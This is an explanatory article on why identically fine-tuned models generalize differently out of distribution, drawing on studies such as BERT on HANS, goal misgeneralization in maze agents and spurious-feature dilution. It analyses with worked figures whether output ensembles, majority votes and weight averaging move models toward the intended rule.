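# Ensembling and weight averaging as remedies for fine-tuning runs that generalize differently

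## Why do identical fine-tuning runs behave differently on new inputs?

Fine-tuning takes a neural network already trained on a large general dataset (the pretrained model) and trains it further on a smaller dataset for one task. This training involves random choices, so repeating it with the same model and data gives a slightly different network each time. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, 100 times on one dataset. The 100 models scored almost alike on ordinary test sentences but very differently on sentences built to expose a particular mistake. This result and others from before 2025 raised the question of whether combining several fine-tuned models would reduce this unreliability.

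### One hundred BERT models

The dataset, MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), consists of sentence pairs, each with a premise and a hypothesis. The model must label the pair "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise.

A model can get many such pairs right by answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were doing this and built a test set, HANS, to find out. One HANS pair has the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor". The premise does not imply the hypothesis, so a model that only checks for matching words gets this pair wrong.

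A *run* is one complete fine-tuning, and its *seed* is the number that fixes the run's random choices. In the BERT experiment, the seed controlled the order of the training pairs and the starting weights of the classifier, a small new layer on top of BERT that outputs the label. Everything else stayed the same, including BERT's own starting weights. New MNLI pairs are *in-distribution* inputs because they resemble the training pairs, while HANS pairs are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) because they differ from the training pairs systematically. The *intended rule* is the one the task's designers wanted, which here is to answer "entailment" only when the premise implies the hypothesis. Checking for matching words is a *proxy*, a different rule that fits the training data about as well but gives different answers on some new inputs. A proxy that relies on an easy surface feature, as this one does,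 is also called a *shortcut*.

All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and they also stayed reasonably close together on five of HANS's six main categories. On the sixth, which contains pairs whose words all match but whose correct answer is "not entailment", accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The table gives McCoy and colleagues' figures for that category, three of its five subcategories, and two comparisons.

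| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, in-distribution | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, words match, answer is "entailment" | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| HANS, words match, answer is "not entailment" | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| – with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| – passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

A model that strictly followed the word-matching proxy would score 0% on the third row, and one that followed the intended rule would score close to 100%. (Three linguists who labelled a sample of HANS averaged 97%.) Guessing would score 50%, and the best of the 100 runs did little better than that on this category. All 100 runs relied on the proxy, and the seed affected how heavily.

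In the row for passive sentences, by contrast, the runs agree, and nearly all of them are wrong. A mistake that all or nearly all runs make on the same inputs is a *shared error*. Shared errors also occur on MNLI, where all 100 runs got 6,526 of the 9,815 test pairs right and all 100 got 526 wrong. Some of those 526 pairs have doubtful labels, but others again have high word overlap.

### Why the training data leave the rule open

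Among MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted 2,158 that support the word-matching proxy and only 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 are weak evidence against the proxy, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model can handle such cases with a second simple rule (answer "contradiction" when a negation disappears) and keep the proxy. When the same researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, BERT did very well on HANS, though its results were mixed on kinds of pair they had left out of the addition. BERT could evidently tell subjects from objects, but ignoring the difference barely hurt a run's performance on the original data.

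D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their simplest example is an epidemic, whose early course depends on the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection D almost only through the growth rate β − 1/D. Many pairs of values for β and D therefore fit the early case counts equally well, but some of those pairs predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart. The pair that a fitting program returns depends on its starting value of D, just as the model that a fine-tuning run returns depends on its seed.

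D'Amour and colleagues found that identically trained models differed from one another, whereas one would expect biased training data that favoured a wrong rule to give them all the same defects. They repeated the MNLI experiment with a larger BERT, which they pretrained five times and fine-tuned 20 times from each pretraining. The 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI, and their rankings on MNLI and HANS were almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27). Picking the run with the best validation score, as practitioners normally do, is therefore close to picking at random for performance on HANS. In models fine-tuned to rate how similar two sentences are, the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in them also varied, from 0.3 to 0.7, while task accuracy barely changed.

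McCoy and colleagues conjecture that runs behave differently because the loss surface (the training error as a function of the model's weights) has many equally attractive local minima, and small differences at the start determine which one a run reaches. Their experiment did not test this, but later work examined the loss surface between these same BERT models.

### Newer models, and runs that split into groups

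There is less evidence on language models newer and larger than BERT, partly because fine-tuning a large model is so expensive that few people compare seeds, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out. But newer models still vary from seed to seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes five fine-tuning runs for each combination of model and dataset, scored by how often the resulting model complies with harmful requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion parameters might score 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Some of that gap may come from randomness in generating the responses rather than in training.

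Many current projects use LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The seed sets the starting values of some of those matrices and, as before, the order of the data. In one such project, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between runs was roughly twice the error bar researchers usually quote. These results measure how much runs vary, but do not establish that the runs follow different rules.

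In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP models to classify the two objects in an image as the same or different. OpenAI had pretrained these models to match pictures with captions. Each model was fine-tuned on one kind of object and then tested on three others. For example, a model trained on random squiggles was tested on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of real objects. The seed changed only the order of the training images, because the models started from fixed pretrained weights.

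In two configurations, the five seeds split into two groups. Of the five vision transformers (networks that can compare any part of an image with any other) trained on squiggles, four scored nearly 100% on all three unfamiliar kinds of object, and one did substantially worse on all three. Of the five convolutional networks trained on handwritten characters, three scored above 80% and two did much worse. Tartaglini and colleagues infer that the order of the training examples determined whether a model learned the solution that generalizes.

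There were only five seeds, and more runs might fill the gap between the groups. No other configuration split this way on all three test sets. Still, the pattern looks different from that of the BERT runs, which spread over a continuous range. Runs can apparently differ in kind as well as in degree. This matters for averaging because combining four models that have the intended rule with one that lacks it is much easier than combining 100 models that all rely on the same proxy.

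The pretrained model also limits how much the fine-tuning seed can affect generalization. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, varying only the pretraining seed, and then fine-tuned each one on a new geometric task. Accuracy on the OOD version of that task ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and in-distribution accuracy was again a poor guide to it. When they fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 different seeds each, most models generalized consistently well or consistently poorly. Only those near the boundary between the two varied much with the fine-tuning seed. The main setup is synthetic and tiny, so the proportions may not carry over to large language models. But if something similar holds there, fine-tuning runs from a pretrained model that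 generalizes poorly will share its weakness, and combining them will not fix it.

### Three remedies

θ₀ denotes the weights of the pretrained model, θ₁ to θₙ the weights from n fine-tuning runs, and p(x; θ) the probabilities that a model with weights θ outputs for an input x.

An *output ensemble* keeps all n models and averages what they output:

p(x) = [p(x; θ₁) + … + p(x; θₙ)] / n

A majority vote is a common variant. An ensemble of neural networks trained with different seeds is called a *deep ensemble*. Its drawback is the extra computation, since every input has to pass through n models.

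A *weight average* is a single model whose parameters are the mean of the runs' parameters:

θ = (θ₁ + … + θₙ) / n

Averaging the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model produces what is usually called a *model soup*. Running it takes no more compute than running one model. It isn't obvious that averaging should work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the average of two good models may be a bad one.

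*WiSE-FT* needs only one fine-tuned run and moves it part of the way back to the pretrained model:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁, with α between 0 and 1

Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary fine-tuned model, and α = 0 gives the pretrained one. Intermediate values may help if fine-tuning damaged some of the pretrained model's useful behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

### Less spread, or the right rule?

A remedy could reduce the spread between runs, so that the outcome depends less on the seed, or it could move the runs towards the intended rule. People who say that averaging makes models "more robust" often don't say which they mean, and the BERT figures show that the two effects can differ greatly.

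In the most variable HANS category, the mean accuracy was 28% and the standard deviation was 12 points. The squared distance from 100% accuracy, averaged over the runs, is 72² + 12² = 5,328, and the spread between runs contributes 144 of that, less than 3%. A remedy that turned every run into a typical run would remove only that 3%, leaving a consistent model that is wrong on 72% of these pairs. On passive sentences, the runs hardly differ, and the models are wrong almost every time. An output ensemble can do better or worse than a typical run, depending on which runs err on which inputs. For the vision transformers trained on squiggles, four of the five runs are nearly always right, so a vote among all five would be both consistent and accurate.

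D'Amour and colleagues drew a related conclusion from 50 image classifiers, which they trained from scratch with only the seed differing. Averaging the outputs of more networks gave better results on ordinary test images, and some of this gain carried over to distorted images. But the more the individual networks varied on a type of distortion, the more of them it took to beat the best single network, and on pixelated images even averaging all 50 did not beat it. Their explanation is that every network has a right answer to contribute on in-distribution inputs, while some networks have learned something worse for other inputs. They recommend choosing a model that meets the application's requirements, or averaging only models that do.

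Following that advice requires knowing which runs are good. The MNLI score doesn't show this, and HANS does only because its creators guessed the proxy in advance.

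## What happens when the outputs of runs with different rules are averaged?

Developers who cannot tell which runs follow the intended rule can still combine all of them in an output ensemble. Whether the combined answer follows the intended rule depends on how many runs follow it, and sometimes on how confident each run is.

### How a deep ensemble works

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the recipe that later studies build on. Researchers already used groups of neural networks to raise accuracy in contests. The new aim was to get probabilities that people could trust, including on unfamiliar inputs. The recipe has four steps:

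1. Choose a training loss that a network minimizes, on average, by outputting the true probabilities. The usual loss for classifiers has this property.
2. Start M networks from different random weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
3. Train each network separately on the whole dataset, shuffling the examples differently each time.
4. For a new input, average the M probabilities for each label and answer with the label that has the highest average.

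Each decision tree in an ensemble is often trained on its own random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this with neural networks and got worse results, probably because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples. Random starting weights and random data order made the networks different enough for averaging to help. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten.

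Fine-tuning runs share their pretrained weights, so one would expect them to be more alike than networks trained from scratch, and ensembling them to help less.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested ensembles of ten networks on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. The ensembles were more accurate on distorted images than any other method compared. They also gave better probabilities, as measured by the Brier score, a squared-error measure for which lower is better. The median score over the distorted versions of CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs) was 0.425 for a single network and 0.299 for the ensemble. On ImageNet the improvement was smaller, from 0.733 to 0.667. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not give the same benefit, so size alone did not explain the gain. Five networks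 gave most of the benefit, and every method did worse as the distortion grew.

These are good results, but distortions such as blurring a photo of a dog make the intended rule harder to apply without changing the correct label. HANS, by contrast, contains inputs on which the intended rule and a specific proxy give opposite answers. An ensemble can therefore do well on the distorted images and still fail on HANS.

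### Averaging probabilities is different from voting

A majority vote selects the label predicted most often across the runs. Averaging probabilities also accounts for each run's confidence, so the two methods can give different answers.

Suppose there are two possible labels and five runs. Three runs give the right label a probability of 0.6, and two give it 0.01. The right label wins a majority vote by three to two. But an ensemble that averages probabilities picks the wrong label, because the two runs that favor it are much more confident than the other three. The right label's average probability is (3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.01) / 5 = 0.364.

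Averaging can also favour the intended rule. If two runs follow it and give the right label a probability of 0.99, while three runs follow a proxy and give it 0.4, the average is 0.636, so the ensemble is right even though a majority vote would be wrong. Whether averaging favours the intended rule or the proxy depends on which produces more confident outputs on the inputs in question, and that has to be measured. When all the runs are nearly certain of their answers, averaging and voting almost always agree.

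### What averaging removes from the error

For squared error there is an exact formula for what an output ensemble gains. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use it as the starting point for a similar formula for averaged weights. On a given input, the expected error of an ensemble of M runs is

error = bias² + variance/M + covariance · (M − 1)/M

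Let y be the right output, f the output of a randomly drawn run, and f̄ the mean output over all runs the training procedure could produce.

- The *bias* is y − f̄, the distance between the right output and the mean output.
- The *variance* is the average of (f − f̄)², which measures how much single runs scatter around the mean.
- The *covariance* is the average product of two members' deviations from f̄. It is positive when members tend to deviate in the same direction.

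The formula follows from squaring the ensemble's deviation from f̄. That deviation is the average of its members' deviations, so its square is the sum of the M members' squared deviations and M(M − 1) products of two different members' deviations, all divided by M².

If the members are independent, the covariance is zero, and adding runs shrinks the variance term towards zero. If all members give identical outputs, the covariance equals the variance, and the ensemble has the same error as a single run. The bias term does not depend on M, so adding runs does not reduce it.

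Whether shared errors count as bias or covariance in this formula depends on what one treats as random. If the pretrained model and dataset are fixed and the seeds are drawn independently, the covariance is zero, and mistakes that all the runs make are part of the bias. If one also treats the pretrained model as random, runs that start from the same one deviate together, and some of those mistakes count as covariance instead. In both cases, averaging more runs from that pretrained model does not remove them.

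Ramé and colleagues connect bias and variance to two kinds of change between training and test data. Bias becomes large when the relation between inputs and labels changes, for example when a colour that went with one digit in training goes with another at test time. Variance becomes large when the inputs look unlike the training inputs, although their proof of this relies on strong simplifying assumptions, such as very wide networks. If they are right, ensembles should help with unusual-looking inputs, as Ovadia and colleagues found, and help much less when a shortcut such as colour no longer predicts the label.

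### Working out the vote

The effect on rules is easiest to see in a simplified case. Suppose that every run follows either the intended rule or one particular proxy, and that a share q of runs follow the intended rule. Consider only inputs on which the two rules give different answers. A vote among five runs follows the intended rule when at least three of them do, which has the probability

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

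For q = 0.4 the three terms are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, which add up to 0.32. The same calculation for other shares and for 25 runs gives the following probabilities that the vote follows the intended rule:

| Share of runs with the intended rule | 1 run | 5 runs | 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
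| 80% | 0.80 | 0.94 | over 0.99 |

Voting makes the more common rule more likely to determine the output. This helps when more than 50% of runs learn the intended rule. When fewer than 50% do, a developer would do better to pick a single run at random than to let 25 runs vote.

The vision transformers that Tartaglini and colleagues trained on squiggles seem to belong in the bottom row, since four of the five generalized well. But five seeds are too few to estimate the true share of good runs precisely. If that share were only 40%, the chance of four or more good runs out of five would still be about 9%.

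The table assumes that the runs are independent draws with the same q. Independent seeds ensure this for runs from one pretrained model, but another pretrained model may have a different q, as Yang and Park's results suggest. Suppose that half of all pretrained models have a q of 0.9 and the other half 0.3. The average q is 0.6, for which the table gives a probability of 0.85 that a vote of 25 runs follows the intended rule. If all 25 runs come from one randomly chosen pretrained model, the probability is only 0.51, because the vote nearly always succeeds when q is 0.9 and nearly always fails when q is 0.3.

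Real runs are also less tidy. Each of the 100 BERT runs was right on some HANS pairs and wrong on others, and their mean accuracy of 28% in the most variable category does not determine how a vote would do. If every run were right on the same 28% of pairs, the vote would score 28%. If the right answers were spread evenly, with 28 runs right on each pair, it would score zero. At best, the right answers would be concentrated on pairs where exactly 51 runs are right, and the vote would then win 28/51 of the pairs, or about 55%. So no arrangement of those runs' answers would let a majority vote do much better than guessing. (Averaging probabilities has no such ceiling, because a confident minority can win.)

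### Error can fall while accuracy falls too

Now suppose that 30% of runs output 1, the correct answer, and the rest output 0. A single run has an expected squared error of 0.70. The average output of very many runs is 0.3, and its squared error is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. In the formula above, the bias² is 0.49 and the variance, which averaging removes, is 0.21. But an average of 0.3 is below the threshold of 0.5, so the ensemble answers 0 every time.

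| Number of runs averaged | Expected squared error | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.53 | 16% |
| 25 | 0.50 | 2% |
| very many | 0.49 | 0% |

The same thing happens with the logarithmic loss used to train most classifiers and language models. If 30% of runs give the right answer a probability of 0.99 and the others give it 0.01, the expected loss is 3.23 for a single run and 1.19 for the average of very many runs, even though the averaged prediction is still wrong.

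*Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) gives general proofs of both effects. Squared error and logarithmic loss are convex, meaning roughly that the loss of an average is never greater than the average of the losses. For any convex loss, adding similar members to an ensemble never raises the expected loss. The share of wrong answers is not a convex loss. Adding members eventually makes errors rarer on inputs where the average of infinitely many runs gives the right label, and more common on inputs where it gives the wrong one.

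A lower loss still has some value. An ensemble that outputs 0.3 is less confidently wrong than a run that outputs 0, and a system could use that difference to pass doubtful cases to a person. But average loss on unfamiliar inputs can fall even as the ensemble becomes more likely to follow the proxy, so anyone who judges it by that loss alone may wrongly conclude that it has moved towards the intended rule.

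### Agents that go for a colour or a shape

The important question is therefore how runs divide between rules, and answering it requires training the same model many times. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with small agents that learn to move through a maze by trial and error. *Goal misgeneralization* means that an agent competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Di Langosco and colleagues had earlier trained agents to reach a yellow line, then made them choose between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents generally went for the gem. If the designers wanted them to look for lines, they had learned the wrong goal.

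Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the maze, which cut the training time per agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, and trained over 1,000 agents. For one experiment they trained 100 agents from scratch to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training mazes. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes and measured its preference for an object as the share of mazes in which it reached that object first. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so a score of 80% amounts to a full preference.

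Choosing between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem. Several showed no preference but still navigated well. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Another 100 agents, trained and tested on black backgrounds, had to choose between a red line and a green one. They split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

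This seems to happen because the agents receive images as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either grid, and the seed affects which one it relies on. Among the agents trained on black backgrounds, the preference for green over red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between a yellow gem and a red line. So the choice of colour grid explains much of the variation, but not all of it.

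Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not test an ensemble, so what follows is inference. If many agents voted on each move, an ensemble faced with a red line and a yellow gem would very probably go for the gem, and would do so more reliably than an agent drawn at random. With a green line, the result would depend on whether more agents went for the gem or for the line. The same ensemble might therefore go for the gem in one test and the line in another.

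With a red line and a green line, the vote would be close to the 50% row of the table, where 25 agents are no more predictable than one. Neither choice would be more correct, since both objects are lines. If the ensemble were evenly divided between going left and going right, small changes in the vote could also send the agent back and forth. Classifiers don't have this problem because they don't make a new choice at every step.

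A few agents with very unusual preferences also turned up when the experiment used 512 seeds, and a vote would normally outnumber them.

### Models that count brackets or check nesting

A task with text-like inputs shows more exactly how seeds divide runs between rules. In *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as true or false. A model could learn to count, answering "true" if the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It could also learn to check nesting, which additionally requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones as the string is read from left to right. The string "(())" passes both tests, while "())(" passes only the counting test.

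Every training string passed both the counting test and the nesting test or failed both, so the training data could not distinguish the two rules. The test strings all had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were nested incorrectly. If nesting is the intended rule, a model that only counts brackets gets 0% of them right, and a model that checks nesting gets 100%.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, a later paper by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), reports results for 270 models, all of which reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On the test strings, 66 models scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%, including only three that scored 100%. Much of this variation came from deliberate differences in the models' design, especially the number of layers. But even with the design fixed, changing only the seed for the starting weights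 or only the seed for the data order shifted test accuracy by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme cases.

So changing the design can improve a vote more than adding runs. None of the one-layer transformers learned to check nesting, so a vote among them could not follow that rule however many seeds it included. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, all scored above 60% on the test strings. When most runs follow a proxy, a design change that gets more than half of them to learn the intended rule makes voting helpful instead of harmful.

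The rule a run follows may also depend on when training stops. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes language models that perform alike on familiar sentences throughout training. On unfamiliar sentences, models trained with some seeds settle on one grammatical rule, while the accuracy of others keeps swinging as competing rules alternate. A vote among such runs could change if training ended a few thousand steps later.

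The bracket models also show how a vote can score better without following the intended rule. Li and colleagues trained 30 one-layer transformers without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. On the test strings, 18 of them followed a third rule, answering "true" if the string began with an opening bracket and "false" otherwise. This rule gets about 55% of the test strings right, because about 55% begin with a closing bracket. The other 12 models counted, or came close to it, and got almost none right.

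The 30 models therefore average about 33%. Li and colleagues did not combine them, but a majority vote would raise accuracy to about 55%, although none of the models checks nesting. On strings that begin with a closing bracket, the 18 models would outvote the other 12 and be right. On all other strings, both groups would answer "true" and be wrong.

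## Do deep ensembles stop following shortcuts?

The voting calculations assumed that every run follows either the intended rule or one particular proxy. Real runs may use several proxies at once, and different runs may use different ones. Averaging can then give the right answer even when every run is wrong, because the runs err in different directions. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) built a theory of ensembles on this effect.

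### How two wrong models can average to a right one

Their example is a classifier for dogs, cows and camels. In the training photos, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. The intended rule is to classify by the animal's shape. One model has learned to use shape and background, and another shape and fur. Both are then given a photo of a brown dog on grass.

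| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first model answers "cow" and the second "camel", but their average favours "dog". Shape contributes to the same label in both models, while the two shortcuts contribute to different labels, so averaging halves their weight. A majority vote would miss the right answer because neither model votes for "dog".

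Averaging models' outputs only corrects mistakes if the models make different ones. If every model scores the same wrong label above the right one, the average does too. With only two labels, models that are wrong on the same example always choose the same wrong label, so averaging their outputs can't correct it. HANS has only two labels, so when all the runs wrongly label a pair "entailment", their average does too.

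Lin and colleagues looked for real examples in WiSE-FT, using CLIP and a version of it fine-tuned on ImageNet. They tested the pretrained model, the fine-tuned model and the average of the two on ImageNet and five variants of it, including sketches and photos of objects in unusual poses. They counted the "FalseFalseTrue" images, which both original models got wrong and the averaged model got right. Images that both original models got right and the averaged model got wrong made up about 0.5% of each dataset. FalseFalseTrue images were much more common, especially in the variants.

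On two of the variants, the number of FalseFalseTrue images, minus the number of opposite cases, exceeded the averaged model's total gain over the better of the two originals. This was possible because the averaged model did worse than the better original on images that only one of the two got right. On those images, the fine-tuned model was often confidently wrong and outweighed the pretrained one. Lin and colleagues try to fix this problem with a modified method called BANG.

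These counts show that the effect occurs outside toy examples. But they come from averaging weights, and a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version probably differ more than two fine-tuning runs do, so evidence about seeds has to come from other experiments.

### Counting the clues

To find out how much an ensemble can gain this way, Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified classifier with three classes. It rests on four assumptions:

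- Each input has several features, and each feature points to one class. *Invariant* features, such as shape, always point to the right class. *Spurious* features, the shortcuts, also pointed to the right class throughout training.
- In a new environment, each shortcut independently keeps its old meaning with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it points to one of the three classes at random. It therefore points to the right class with probability 1 − 2p/3 and to each wrong class with probability p/3.
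- Each model uses some of the features, weights them equally and picks the class with the most features pointing to it.
- Training data are unlimited and noise is small, so every model is almost perfect in-distribution.

Suppose two models each use two invariant features and three shortcuts, with no features in common. When p = 0.9, each shortcut points to the right class with probability 0.4 and to each wrong class with probability 0.3.

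A single model starts with two points for the right class. It is wrong if all three shortcuts point to the same wrong class, which happens with probability 2 × 0.3³ = 0.054. If two shortcuts point to one wrong class and the third points to the other, the right class ties with a wrong one at two points each. This happens with probability 6 × 0.3³ = 0.162, and the model gets half of these cases wrong. Its total error is 0.054 + 0.081 = 0.135, so its accuracy is 0.865.

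In general, the accuracy of one model is 1 − 5p³/27. The paper's main text has 1 − p³/9, which leaves out the outright failures and would give 0.919. The proof in the appendix has the correct formula, and a simulation by Lin and colleagues gave 0.866.

The ensemble has four invariant features and six shortcuts. It fails outright if all six shortcuts point to the same wrong class, or if five do and the sixth points to the other wrong class. The combined probability of these cases is about 0.010. Ties occur when five shortcuts point to one wrong class and the sixth to the right one, or when the shortcuts split four to two between the wrong classes. Their probability is about 0.034, and half of them count as errors. The ensemble's accuracy is therefore about 0.973, so the error falls from 13.5% to 2.7%.

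The gain follows a general pattern. For a model with n_v invariant features and n_s shortcuts, accuracy rises with the quantity

t = [(1 − p) · n_s + n_v] / √n_s

The numerator of t measures how strongly the features favour the right class on average, and the denominator measures the random scatter from the shortcuts. Combining two such models with no shared features doubles the numerator but multiplies the denominator by only √2, so t grows by a factor of √2. If the two models use exactly the same features, both parts double and t stays the same. An ensemble can also do worse than its better member, for example when the other member has learned no invariant features.

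### When the shortcuts fail together

The most important assumption is that shortcuts fail independently. If all six shortcuts point to the same wrong class, they outweigh the four invariant features and the ensemble fails. Each member also fails, because its three shortcuts outweigh its two invariant features.

In the theory, the six shortcuts are very unlikely to all agree on a wrong class, doing so about 0.15% of the time at p = 0.9. In photographs this may happen often, because features that a network treats as separate can have a common cause. Moving a dog from a living room to a field changes the ground's colour and texture, the lighting and the horizon at once, and each of those may point to "cow".

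The next table shows how much this matters at p = 0.9. The first two rows come from Lin and colleagues, and the other two follow from the same counting.

| How the shortcuts behave | One model | Two-model ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Fail independently, no shared features | 0.865 | 0.973 |
| Fail independently, one shortcut and one invariant feature shared | 0.865 | 0.946 |
| All move together in 10% of environments | 0.82 | 0.92 |
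| Always move together | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the third row, about 70% of the ensemble's remaining errors occur in environments where the shortcuts move together, although these are only a tenth of all environments. Adding more models of the same kind would remove most of the other errors but leave these.

The ensemble depends on shortcuts exactly as much as its members do, since two of a single model's five features are invariant and so are four of the ensemble's ten. It improves because each shortcut has a tenth of the total weight instead of a fifth, so more shortcuts must point to the same wrong class before the ensemble predicts it.

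Dilution is practical because it doesn't require knowing what the shortcuts are. Lin and colleagues contrast it with methods that try to make a model use only invariant features, which have worked poorly on real datasets. They acknowledge that an ensemble may still fail in the worst case. Their accuracy figures are averages over environments in which shortcuts change at random, so they are of little use to a developer who expects one particular shortcut to reverse or who faces an adversary who can choose the background.

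At p = 0.9, a shortcut still points to the right class with probability 0.4 and to each of the two wrong classes with probability 0.3. A large enough ensemble of models that used only shortcuts, all different and independent, would therefore approach 100% accuracy without using the intended rule, the animal's shape.

### Thirty-two coloured patches

Lin and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches. During training, each patch's colour revealed the digit. When the digit was a 5, for example, the first patch was always white and the second always yellow. At test time, each patch independently took a random colour with probability p, drawn from ten colours that included the one that matched the digit. In this dataset, MultiColorMNIST, the digit's shape is the intended feature and the patches are 32 separate shortcuts. A second dataset, SingleColorMNIST,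 gave all 32 patches the same colour, so it had only one shortcut.

The small networks had two layers and 64 hidden units, and started from different random weights. On MultiColorMNIST at p = 0.70, two networks scored about 71% and 72%, and their ensemble scored 78.6%. At p = 0.90, the networks scored 26.0% and 26.6%, and the ensemble scored 29.3%. To see which patches a network used, Lin and colleagues blacked out one patch at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. Each network depended on its own subset of patches, and the ensemble used more patches than either network.

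Ensembling did not help on SingleColorMNIST, where both networks and the ensemble scored between 37.4% and 37.6% at p = 0.70. Larger ensembles from a separate set of runs showed the same difference between the two datasets.

| Networks averaged | 32 shortcuts, p = 0.7 | 32 shortcuts, p = 0.9 | One shortcut, p = 0.7 | One shortcut, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 26.7% | 37.4% | 19.3% |
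| 2 | 78.9% | 29.9% | 37.3% | 19.2% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 32.7% | 37.4% | 19.2% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 34.5% | 37.4% | 19.2% |

The networks on SingleColorMNIST scored almost exactly what a model that looked only at the colour would score. When the colour is randomized with probability p, it is still right with probability 1 − 0.9p, because a tenth of the random draws happen to give the right colour. A colour-only model would therefore score 37% at p = 0.7 and 19% at p = 0.9. The networks had learned practically nothing but the colour rule, so averaging sixteen of them gave the same rule.

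On MultiColorMNIST, the ensembles improved but still relied on colour. A digit's shape always indicates the correct label, so a model that used only shape would score the same at every p. The sixteen-network ensemble dropped from 86.8% to 34.5% as the colours became less reliable. Its advantage over a single network could come entirely from using more patches. At p = 0.7, each patch shows the right colour with probability 0.37 and each wrong colour with probability 0.07. A rule that ignored the digit and chose the label favoured by the most patches would be right over 95% of the time, well above any of the ensembles. At p = 0.9, it would be right a little under 60% of the time.

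So the experiment supports the claim that models trained with different seeds can rely on different shortcuts, and that averaging benefits from this, but it does not show that the ensemble relied more on the digit.

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) describes a case where every run would provably learn the only available shortcut. The classifier is a logistic regression with one intended signal, one shortcut and a penalty on large weights. If the intended signal is noisy and the shortcut agrees with the training labels more often, the trained classifier follows the shortcut alone. In one of Li's settings, the shortcut is right for 90% of training examples and the intended signal for 77.5%. When the shortcut is right only 35% of the time in a new environment, the classifier's error there approaches 65%. Li did not study ensembles,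 but this training problem has a single best solution, so fully trained runs would all reach it whatever their seeds. Neural networks have many possible solutions, but they seem to have learned the colour rule just as consistently.

### Digits on photographs

MultiColorMNIST randomizes its shortcuts, whereas HANS includes inputs where one shortcut consistently gives the wrong answer. Hidayat (2026) studied a case closer to HANS in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology. It deserves less weight than a peer-reviewed paper, but it directly measures how often an ensemble follows a shortcut.

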